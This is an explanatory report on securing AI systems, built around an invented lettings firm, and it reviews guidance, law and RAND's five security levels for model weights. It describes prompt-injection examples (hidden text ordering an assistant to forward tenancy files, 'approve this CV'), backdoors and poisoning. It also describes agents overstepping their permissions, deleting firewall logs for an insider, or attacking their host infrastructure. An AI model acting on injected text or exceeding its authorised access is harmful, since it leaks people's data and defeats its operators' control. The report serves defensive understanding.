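# Securing AI model weights, data, applications, infrastructure and AI-generated code: the practices and the evidence for them

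## What has to be protected in an AI system, and from whom

AI security is the part of computer security concerned with keeping attackers from stealing AI systems, tampering with them or disabling them, and with limiting the harm these systems can do with the access people give them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to early work on inputs that fool classifiers and on corrupted training data, when a model was usually one component of a larger program and did a narrow task such as recognising images or spotting fraud. Companies now use far more general models to write software, answer customers and support decisions, so there is more to protect.

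An AI system has five assets to protect. The first is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the parameters that encode the model's core capabilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The other four are the data the model learns from and handles, the application people build on it, the infrastructure (the machines it runs on), and the code that AI writes.

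Security engineers ask whether someone could steal an asset, alter it or shut it down. These threats correspond to three properties that need protection, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a practice guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines confidentiality as preserving the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as guarding against improper change or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. The same terms apply to AI, but integrity also covers a model's output. NIST's Vassilev, in a presentation on attacks against AI, counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker causes a model to give incorrect output. An attacker can do that with a carefully worded input, without changing any file on the server.

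### An example firm

Tarnwick Lettings, an invented firm, manages rented flats for landlords. It downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run and modify. Tarnwick's engineers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of data) with eight years of tenant records. The fine-tuned model runs on rented servers as an assistant for the office staff. It can read the shared mailbox, open tenancy files, send replies, and book and pay contractors, which makes it an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools. A separate coding agent writes part of the tenant portal, the website where tenants report faults and check their rent accounts.

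Anyone can download the original weights, so only the fine-tuned weights are secret. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that models can memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them later. A thief who copies Tarnwick's version may therefore also obtain fragments of the tenant records.

### One email's path through the system

A tenant writes that her boiler has failed and attaches a heating engineer's quote. By then, an attacker has already had two good opportunities. Someone could have altered the model before Tarnwick downloaded it, perhaps to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone with access to the tenant records could also have poisoned them by planting material to change how the model behaves. Google gives the example of an insider who mislabels examples for an abuse-detection model so that it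 misses certain kinds of abuse. The records are also worth stealing, and a gang that locks Tarnwick out of them can stop the firm from retraining its model.

The application now places the tenant's words beneath Tarnwick's own instructions and sends everything to the model as a single text, the prompt. Suppose the attached quote contains an instruction, in white type invisible on the page, to forward every tenancy file in the building to an outside address. The model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can breach confidentiality without anyone breaking into a server. How much leaks depends on whether the assistant can open one tenant's file or the whole archive.

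The prompt travels to a rented server, where the model runs on an accelerator (a chip built for the model's arithmetic). Whoever controls that server could copy the weights, read the tenant's correspondence or replace the model file. An outsider could flood the service with requests until the staff cannot use it, so Google recommends limiting the rate of requests. If the application logs prompts and answers, the logs form a second copy of the mailbox, often in a place nobody thought held personal data.

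The model outputs a request to book the engineer and pay a deposit, and the application carries it out. If an attacker has inserted different bank details, the firm loses money at this step. Harmful actions can also happen without an attacker. Google uses the term "rogue actions" for unintended actions that a model's output triggers, including mistakes, such as when an agent misreads an email and sends its user to the wrong address.

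Last, the portal shows the tenant her booking. The coding agent wrote that page and left out the check that a record belongs to the person requesting it. Anyone who changes one number in the page's web address can read a neighbour's rent account. Web developers have made this mistake for decades, and an attacker can exploit it without interacting with the model.

### What AI adds to ordinary computer security

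Much of Tarnwick's exposure comes from ordinary security failures, such as leaked passwords and unpatched servers. But AI changes the problem in important ways.

One difference from conventional software is that a model's behaviour comes from data. A programmer can point to the line of a conventional program that approves a refund, but nobody can find the equivalent in a model by reading its weights. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attribute new kinds of attack to this statistical, data-based character, including manipulation of training data and inputs that extract private information from a model. Google advises developers to treat a model as a program rather than as a passive file, because any change to it can have large and unpredictable effects. Fixing a fault in the model itself can mean gathering new data and retraining for weeks or months.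 Because inspecting a model reveals so little, security depends heavily on provenance, a verifiable record of where data, models and code came from and who changed them. If Tarnwick learns in June that someone tampered with its records in March, it can use provenance to identify which models to discard.

A language model also receives instructions and data in the same text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a person types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a job applicant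 hides "approve this CV" in a CV, a screening system may therefore select them for interview.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should design systems to limit the damage it can do. The conclusion, which David C presents as a strong likelihood, rests on how present models work and on professional judgement. One rule for limiting the damage, which the article takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, Tarnwick's assistant could look up a tenant's file and request a repair while reading that tenant's email, but it could not pay anyone. The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

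An AI model's weights also concentrate a lot of value in a file or set of files. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of the research and development behind leading models' weights at billions of dollars. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, although the thief still needs suitable hardware to run a very large model. This risk matters far more to a company that trains such a model than to Tarnwick.

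AI produces code faster than people read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they join the product, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review covered much of the difference. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses defects and incidents.

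The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations and found about half as many human review comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Comments also declined on pull requests with no trace of AI, perhaps because developers used AI without leaving a trace or because busy reviewers are reading everything less closely. Neither study counted security flaws.

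### The attackers

Amateurs have little money and mostly use methods that others have published. At Tarnwick, an amateur might be a bored tenant who pastes a trick from a forum into a repair request. Criminals want money, which they can get by redirecting payments, selling tenant records or locking files for ransom.

Insiders already have access, so perimeter defences don't stop them. Cawthra and colleagues name both malicious insiders and honest mistakes as causes of damage to data, and the mistakes are probably more common at a firm like Tarnwick. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists "human talent" with algorithms, data and computing power as elements a developer must protect, because privileged operators' access and decisions affect everything else.

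States can spend years on one target, recruit or coerce staff, and tamper with equipment before it is delivered. Their obvious targets are the developers of the most capable models, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that states were targeting American AI capabilities. A defence that suits Tarnwick would be far too weak for such a developer, which is why RAND grades security in five levels, by how capable an attacker a system can withstand.

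A compromised supplier gives any of these attackers a way in. Tarnwick depends on the model's publisher, the site that hosts the download, the company that rents out the servers, and hundreds of free software packages whose maintainers it has never met. An attacker who corrupts one of these suppliers reaches all of that supplier's customers at once.

The newest entry on the list is an AI agent acting outside its authorisation. It may do so because an outsider has injected instructions, because it has misread its task, or because exceeding its permissions was a quick way to finish the job. Such an agent resembles an insider because it holds working passwords and its activity looks routine. Gekker and colleagues include AI systems attacking the infrastructure that hosts them among the threats developers should model. The section on incidents describes actual cases.

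### Basic security tools

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. It protects weights on a stolen disk and an email crossing the internet. But a processor normally needs unscrambled data to compute, so ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable in a running server's memory. Confidential computing aims to close that gap by processing data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted and hidden from the machine's operator.

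A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good formula nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Tarnwick can compute the hash of the model it downloaded and compare it with the hash on the developer's website. But an attacker who controls the website can replace both the model and the published hash, so the two would still match.

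Digital signatures deal with that weakness. The developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that it has not changed since it was signed, but the file may still be unsafe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. If the assistant can pay only contractors whom a manager has already approved, a successful prompt injection cannot make it send money to a stranger. Restricting access is less convenient, and permissions tend to accumulate as staff ask for exceptions.

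A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. Tarnwick's coding agent can run its half-finished programs in one, away from the tenant database and the open internet. The protection depends on how strong the isolation is, and any access that engineers grant so that the agent can do useful work, such as permission to download packages, could also give a program a way out.

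### What each kind of evidence can establish

Expert guidance can appear quickly when a technology is new and can include experience that nobody has measured, but it is weaker evidence of whether a given measure works. Gekker and colleagues drew their priorities from more than 20 experts, 14 of whom took part in a scoring workshop. They disclose that several of them work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. They had independent reviewers look for that bias. Numerical scores do not necessarily make guidance more objective. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats they might reduce, but RAND calls the ranking a starting point because each organisation's risks differ.

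Threat models and calculations make assumptions explicit and work out what follows from them. Suppose a developer sets an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, at 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would then need 100 days to send out 1,000 gigabytes of weights. This result assumes that the cap covers every route out and that the thief can't shrink the file first, and only a test can show whether those assumptions hold.

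In a controlled experiment, researchers attack a system under known conditions. One success proves that a weakness exists, so a single laboratory result can overturn a claim of security. It does not show how often criminals exploit the weakness or whether they would find it worth the effort. Tests of defences are also limited to the attacks that the researchers tried. If a filter cuts the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) from 60% to 5% in a test, an attacker who studies the filter may succeed much more often.

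Scans of live systems and code repositories measure how common a weakness is in practice, which laboratory tests cannot do. They detect only what is visible from outside. A scan might find thousands of AI servers that accept requests without a password, but miss those behind a company firewall and not show whether anyone has abused the ones it found. The repository study of 224 organisations has a similar limitation. It found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its period, but code that developers pasted in from a chatbot may carry no trace.

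An incident report shows that an attack can happen outside the laboratory, and a good one describes the chain of failures in detail. But companies miss some intrusions and don't disclose others, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. Reports also under-represent defences that worked, because attacks that fail at the first step are rarely written up.

Surveys and company disclosures can show what happens inside organisations, which scans cannot. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) drew on survey answers from 2,590 developers at one multinational software company. Of those who answered a question on keeping up with code reviews, 56% found it harder than before AI-assisted coding and 22% found it easier. Only 9% of the developers invited gave usable answers, and the most overloaded may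 be overrepresented because they were keenest to reply, or underrepresented because they lacked time. In interviews, developers with heavy reviewing loads complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, but survey respondents on balance reported fewer repeated mistakes than before. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. Based on the interviews, Newman and colleagues think it more likely that developers turned to the tools because they were already falling behind than that the tools made keeping up harder.

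## What official guidance and law ask for

Government agencies, standards bodies and research institutes have published a lot of advice on securing AI, but very little of it is binding. The advice is expert judgement, so its weight depends on who wrote it, for whom and by what method, and on whether it is a draft, a finished document or a legal duty.

### The documents and their status

In April 2024 seven agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The guide is for organisations that run an externally developed model on premises or in a private cloud, which is roughly Tarnwick's position. It predates the wide use of AI agents, but its instructions on storing weights are still among the most specific in any government document.

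Six agencies from the same five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, announced on 1 May. The guidance is final and voluntary, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they include rules for high-stakes actions, presumably because many readers will not limit agents to low-risk tasks. They explain the main risks through hypothetical scenarios, which illustrate how a failure could unfold but are not evidence of how often failures happen.

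ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard with 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of data and models. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 after a public enquiry and a vote, and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements, but a European standard binds a company only if a law or contract calls for it or the company claims to conform. A companion document covers how to assess conformance, so a customer can ask a supplier for more than a general assurance.

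NIST has several relevant projects, and most are unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, applied NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and the profile interprets them for AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is about protecting the AI system itself. NIST planned to follow this preliminary draft with a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as reviewing comments. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The subject has not changed.)

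The control overlays are further behind. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, adapted to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By early December 2026, it had published only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026).

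Organisations can choose how much of the overlays to adopt, but contracts can make NIST's voluntary texts compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that SP 800-53 binds many federal contractors, and that a new NIST draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, could become binding in the same way. That draft divides responsibility between data centre operators, their tenants and model owners, and focuses mostly on operators. Comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November, with comments open until 18 December.

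Two broad collections from outside government are RAND's guide and the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association whose members include cloud and security companies. RAND's guide combines baseline controls with further measures for each stage of a system's life. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and companies can use it to assess themselves or their suppliers. Narrower documents cover single assets in more detail. They include the ten data practices that agencies published in May 2025 and the SL5 standard for defending weights against states.

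The table compares the main documents. "Detail" means several specific instructions for an asset, "brief" means general coverage, and "none" means no separate controls. The entries for NIST's two projects reflect their announced scope.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Weights | Data | Application | Infrastructure | AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Final, voluntary | Detail | Brief | Brief | Detail | None |
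| Australian Signals Directorate, on agents | Final, voluntary | None | Brief | Detail | Brief | None |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Final standard, voluntary | Brief | Detail | Brief | Detail | None |
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Brief | Brief | Brief | Brief | None |
| NIST, control overlays | Outline for one use of five | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned | None |
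| RAND, AI security guide | Published, voluntary | Detail | Detail | Detail | Detail | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix* | Published, voluntary | Brief | Detail | Detail | Detail | None |

The last column is empty because advice on generated code mostly appears in separate guidance for software developers.

### The controls they share

Eight controls recur across these documents, all from ordinary computer security. The Australian Signals Directorate argues that this is appropriate because AI systems run on the same software, hardware and networks as other computer systems.

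The agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Largely the same agencies wrote both joint guides, and ETSI cites earlier documents from NIST, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Australian Signals Directorate. If these organisations share a blind spot, it will probably appear in all of their documents.

An asset inventory comes first. The UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, which ETSI developed into its standard, requires organisations to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and how they depend on one another. Tarnwick's inventory would include the downloaded model, every fine-tuned copy, the tenant records, the prompt logs and both agents. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry that ties each identity to an authorised role. Operators should regularly compare the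 registry with the agents that are running and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it, so that a test agent left on by mistake cannot open anything.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* calls for phishing-resistant login. Many companies send staff a one-time code, which an attacker can collect on a fake login page and enter on the real one seconds later. A hardware security key or passkey signs a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made on the fake page does not work on the real site. Neither helps if the attacker already controls a computer where someone has logged in. Agents cannot use a security key as a person does, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and requiring both ends of every connection to prove their identity. It warns against keys that never change or that several agents share.

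To enforce least privilege, a system must check permissions at every action, and it must check who is asking. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent obtains its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them, so an attacker who compromises a connected scheduling tool can use functions that should need fresh approval for each request. In another scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, although the insider had no right to delete the logs.

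Network separation keeps a break-in from spreading. The 2024 guide tells operators to isolate the storage that holds weights, for example in a highly restricted part of the network. The 2026 guidance recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains.

Models are harder to patch because the effects of a change are hard to predict. The 2024 guide therefore tells operators to fully evaluate a new model version for accuracy, performance and security before they deploy it. A known flaw stays open until that evaluation is finished. Tarnwick can reduce the problem by patching the server's operating system on its usual schedule and saving the long evaluation for changes to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that operators should be able to return to an earlier version they know behaves well.

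Logging should cover more than the conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording tool use in human-readable form, recording any change in an agent's identity or privileges, and denying agents write access to the logs. Denying write access would have stopped the patching agent from destroying evidence. The agencies acknowledge that agent logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so a company that records everything can still miss an attack.

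Incident response means deciding in advance what to do when a defence fails. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to write and test procedures for detecting a compromised agent, containing it and recovering. Tarnwick might rehearse cancelling the assistant's passwords, stopping its payments and restoring the previous version. Official advice still lacks detail. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, leaves for future work updating NIST's general incident guide and dividing responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

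Decommissioning is easy to neglect because the system is no longer useful by then. The 2024 guide calls for models and cryptographic keys to be irretrievably deleted once a process no longer needs them. Destroying the key can be the quickest way to dispose of encrypted weights, because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the file. Deletion matters for Tarnwick because an old fine-tuned model may contain fragments of tenant records. RAND places decommissioning in the design stage as well as in operation, so an organisation should plan the deletion before it builds the system.

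### Additional limits on agents

The shared controls do not specify how much an agent should be able to do alone. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests assigning planning, reading and acting to separate agents. Under the agencies' guidance, several agents must agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action also needs a human's approval.

Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they fail in different ways. If Tarnwick shows the same doctored invoice to three copies of one model, all three may approve it. A human reviewer is more independent but has limited time, and the Australian Signals Directorate recognises that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. This is a good reason to keep the set of high-stakes actions small enough for someone to examine each request properly.

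The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and withdrawing some of it after failures. Tarnwick could begin with an assistant that only drafts replies, then let it book contractors, and let it make payments last, if at all. Phasing limits the damage the agent can do while staff learn how it behaves. But a few months without an incident do not prove that the agent can resist an attack, because nobody may have attacked it yet.

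### How RAND ranks controls

A small firm cannot adopt hundreds of controls at once, so it needs to know which to adopt first. RAND groups its controls into 15 families, 11 of which appear in all four stages of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation). Within each stage, the controls are ranked by a weighted sum. The threats used in that sum come from lists by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and OWASP, a community of application security specialists.

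In a weighted sum of this kind, each threat has a weight for its importance, and a control's score is the total weight of the threats it addresses:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w is the weight of a threat, and a is 1 if the control addresses that threat and 0 if it does not. In an invented example, request screening addresses prompt injection (weight 4) and flooding of the service (weight 2), so it scores 6. Access control addresses theft of the model's weights (weight 4) and tampering with records (weight 3), so it scores 7 and ranks first.

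The ranking depends on how the list divides up threats, so it can change even when the firm and its attackers stay the same. If someone splits prompt injection into two entries, one for instructions that users type and one for instructions hidden in documents, and gives each a weight of 4, request screening rises to 10 and overtakes access control.

Such a score also does not measure how well a control works. Suppose screening stops one attack in ten and access control stops nine in ten. Multiplying the scores by those rates reduces screening's from 10 to 1 and access control's from 7 to 6.3, so the order reverses again. A firm would need experiments to find such rates.

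Adding up scores treats controls as independent. Two similar filters can both rank near the top, although the second adds little once the first is in place. Other controls depend on each other. For example, encrypting weights achieves very little if every employee can obtain the key. The sum also leaves out cost, which may be the deciding factor for a firm of Tarnwick's size.

The method makes the judgements behind a ranking easier to challenge, because a firm can change a weighting and see how the ranking shifts. That makes RAND's order a reasonable starting point for an organisation with few controls and no threat model of its own.

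### What the law requires

The laws that deal directly with model weights apply to developers of the most capable models. Tarnwick's legal security duties come mainly from data protection law, and ETSI reminds everyone in the AI supply chain that they may have obligations under that law.

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct duty in Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not define "adequate" or specify a security level or class of attacker.

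The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, from July 2025, spells out the duty in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption in storage and in transit, and a register of every device and location that stores them. The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, since a thief gains little when a more capable model is free to download, but the developer may still have commercial reasons to protect the weights.

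The Act has a separate cybersecurity rule, Article 15, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. It covers data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not prescribe the practices, so developers can update their defences without waiting for new legislation. However, a developer can also comply with a weak plan if it describes the plan accurately and carries it out.

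SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a developer may not have to report a theft that hasn't yet injured anyone, although that is when a warning would help other developers most.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies on a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could matter a good deal under these laws, because regulators can read what a developer has promised in its published framework, but someone still has to check that the developer does it.

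## Protecting model weights: threat models and security levels

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection for the most capable models, but what is adequate depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Later standards work has adopted this scale.

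Weights are in some ways easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture (the structure that the weights fill), and any of them can leak it from memory. Few people need direct access to the weights, even if they use the model all day. The weights of a leading model also take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to copy them.

### Attack routes and attackers

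RAND's researchers reviewed published sources and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies and four more had done so earlier. The others were six national security officials, six security specialists from industry and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers used this material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors (ways an attacker can get closer to the weights) in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

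| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Finding a flaw in the encryption behind a login |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
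| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reading the radio signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Corrupting code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Placing a spy in a job at the company |

Some of these attacks are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Each category is a separate route to the same weights, so defending against one does not make up for neglecting another. For example, strong encryption on the main copy does not stop an attacker who finds an unencrypted copy that an engineer left on a test server.

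The five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), are based on the resources behind an operation. OC1 covers hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks. OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate effort, and OC3 covers major criminal groups and company insiders. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, so one intelligence agency can appear in both classes. The top nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer could face one just by being on a long list of targets.

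The experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that one operation succeeds with that vector against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, if each operation had a hypothetical 10% chance and 20 groups tried independently, that chance would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

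These scores determine the security level at which most defences first appear. A defence against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. The researchers then adjusted the lists of defences with the experts, for example to add backup defences.

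The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks, so the researchers had to judge what the central opinion was. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed about espionage, physical attacks and the most capable attackers, which matter most at the top of the scale.

RAND thinks the estimates may be too low, because many of the national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they know about never become public. Cost estimates can also lead analysts to underestimate the threat. An analyst might estimate that a way to break into a popular browser costs $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

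### From SL1 to SL5

Each level has a goal, which is to stop certain attackers, and a benchmark, which is the minimum set of measures that experts think this requires. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND based the benchmarks on judgement and did not test them against attackers. A developer that carries out every SL3 measure has therefore followed expert advice, but has not shown that it can stop a criminal syndicate.

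At SL1, the developer keeps sensitive data inside the company, encrypts the weights as best it can, limits who can access them and requires two-factor authentication at login. It should buy standard security products, because a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than to fix them.

SL2 should stop professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. Its most important measure for weights is to keep fewer copies. The developer stores them only on servers and tracks every copy on its network, because it cannot protect copies it doesn't know about. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on their laptops. At SL2, staff also log in with hardware security keys for sensitive work, and outside specialists test the defences. Most of these measures are ordinary good practice, and a firm such as Tarnwick could adopt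 many of them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 adds insiders and organised criminals. RAND groups them because defending against each takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. To stop insiders, the developer has to limit what authorised people can do. It can do this with a narrow interface, a small program between staff and the weights. A researcher sends it a batch of test questions and gets back the answers, but it has no command for copying the weights. The program should contain very little outside code, so that security staff can check all of it. The most sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and the developer runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

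The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces reduce the conflict by letting hundreds of researchers use a model while only a few can access the weights file.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services. These attackers may hold many zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, so the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It needs physical devices that limit how fast data can leave the weight storage, and confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs. It also bans personal devices near the storage, vets investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and stages attempts to steal its own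 weights. Many of these measures slow work down, and the experts disagreed most about the ones that slow it most.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations. Except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and everyone who comes near them is supervised. Encryption keys cannot be recovered, so a developer that loses one also loses whatever it protects. The model takes the same time to return every answer, so outsiders learn nothing from the timing. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if this prolongs the outage.

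The benchmarks also call for more independent layers of defence at higher levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If n layers fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pⁿ. When p is 20%, this is 4% for two layers, 0.16% for four and about 0.0003% for eight.

In practice, layers often share a weakness. Suppose that with probability q an attacker can bribe one administrator who is able to switch them all off. The chance of a breach is then

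q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With q at 1%, this gives about 5% for two layers, 1.2% for four and 1.0% for eight. The last four layers add very little protection, and the developer would gain more by making sure no single person can disable every layer.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into a standard that developers can implement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1, is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, with 43 controls from 10 of its families. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, because a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on them now. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

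The draft assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, years to spend on the operation, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. It is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more for internal research than for sale. This matters because a company that uses a model only internally can cut its network off from the internet.

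Inside that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is within a single building, and hardware caps the data leaving it. Only tested and digitally signed code runs in an enclave. Experiments that AI models write and run take place in sandboxes outside the enclaves.

For example, NIST's control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two people to approve certain privileged actions but leaves each organisation to specify which ones. In the overlay, Thiergart and colleagues direct organisations towards actions that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. The system should enforce the rule technically, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it.

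A simple way to split a binary key K between two custodians is to generate a random binary number A of the same length, then give A to one custodian and B = A ⊕ K to the other. The operation ⊕ compares two numbers digit by digit and returns 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101, and A ⊕ B gives back K. A thief who steals only A learns nothing about K, because every possible key is still equally likely.

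Splitting the key protects against one dishonest or hacked custodian. It fails if both custodians collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff. It also protects little if the second person approves every request out of habit.

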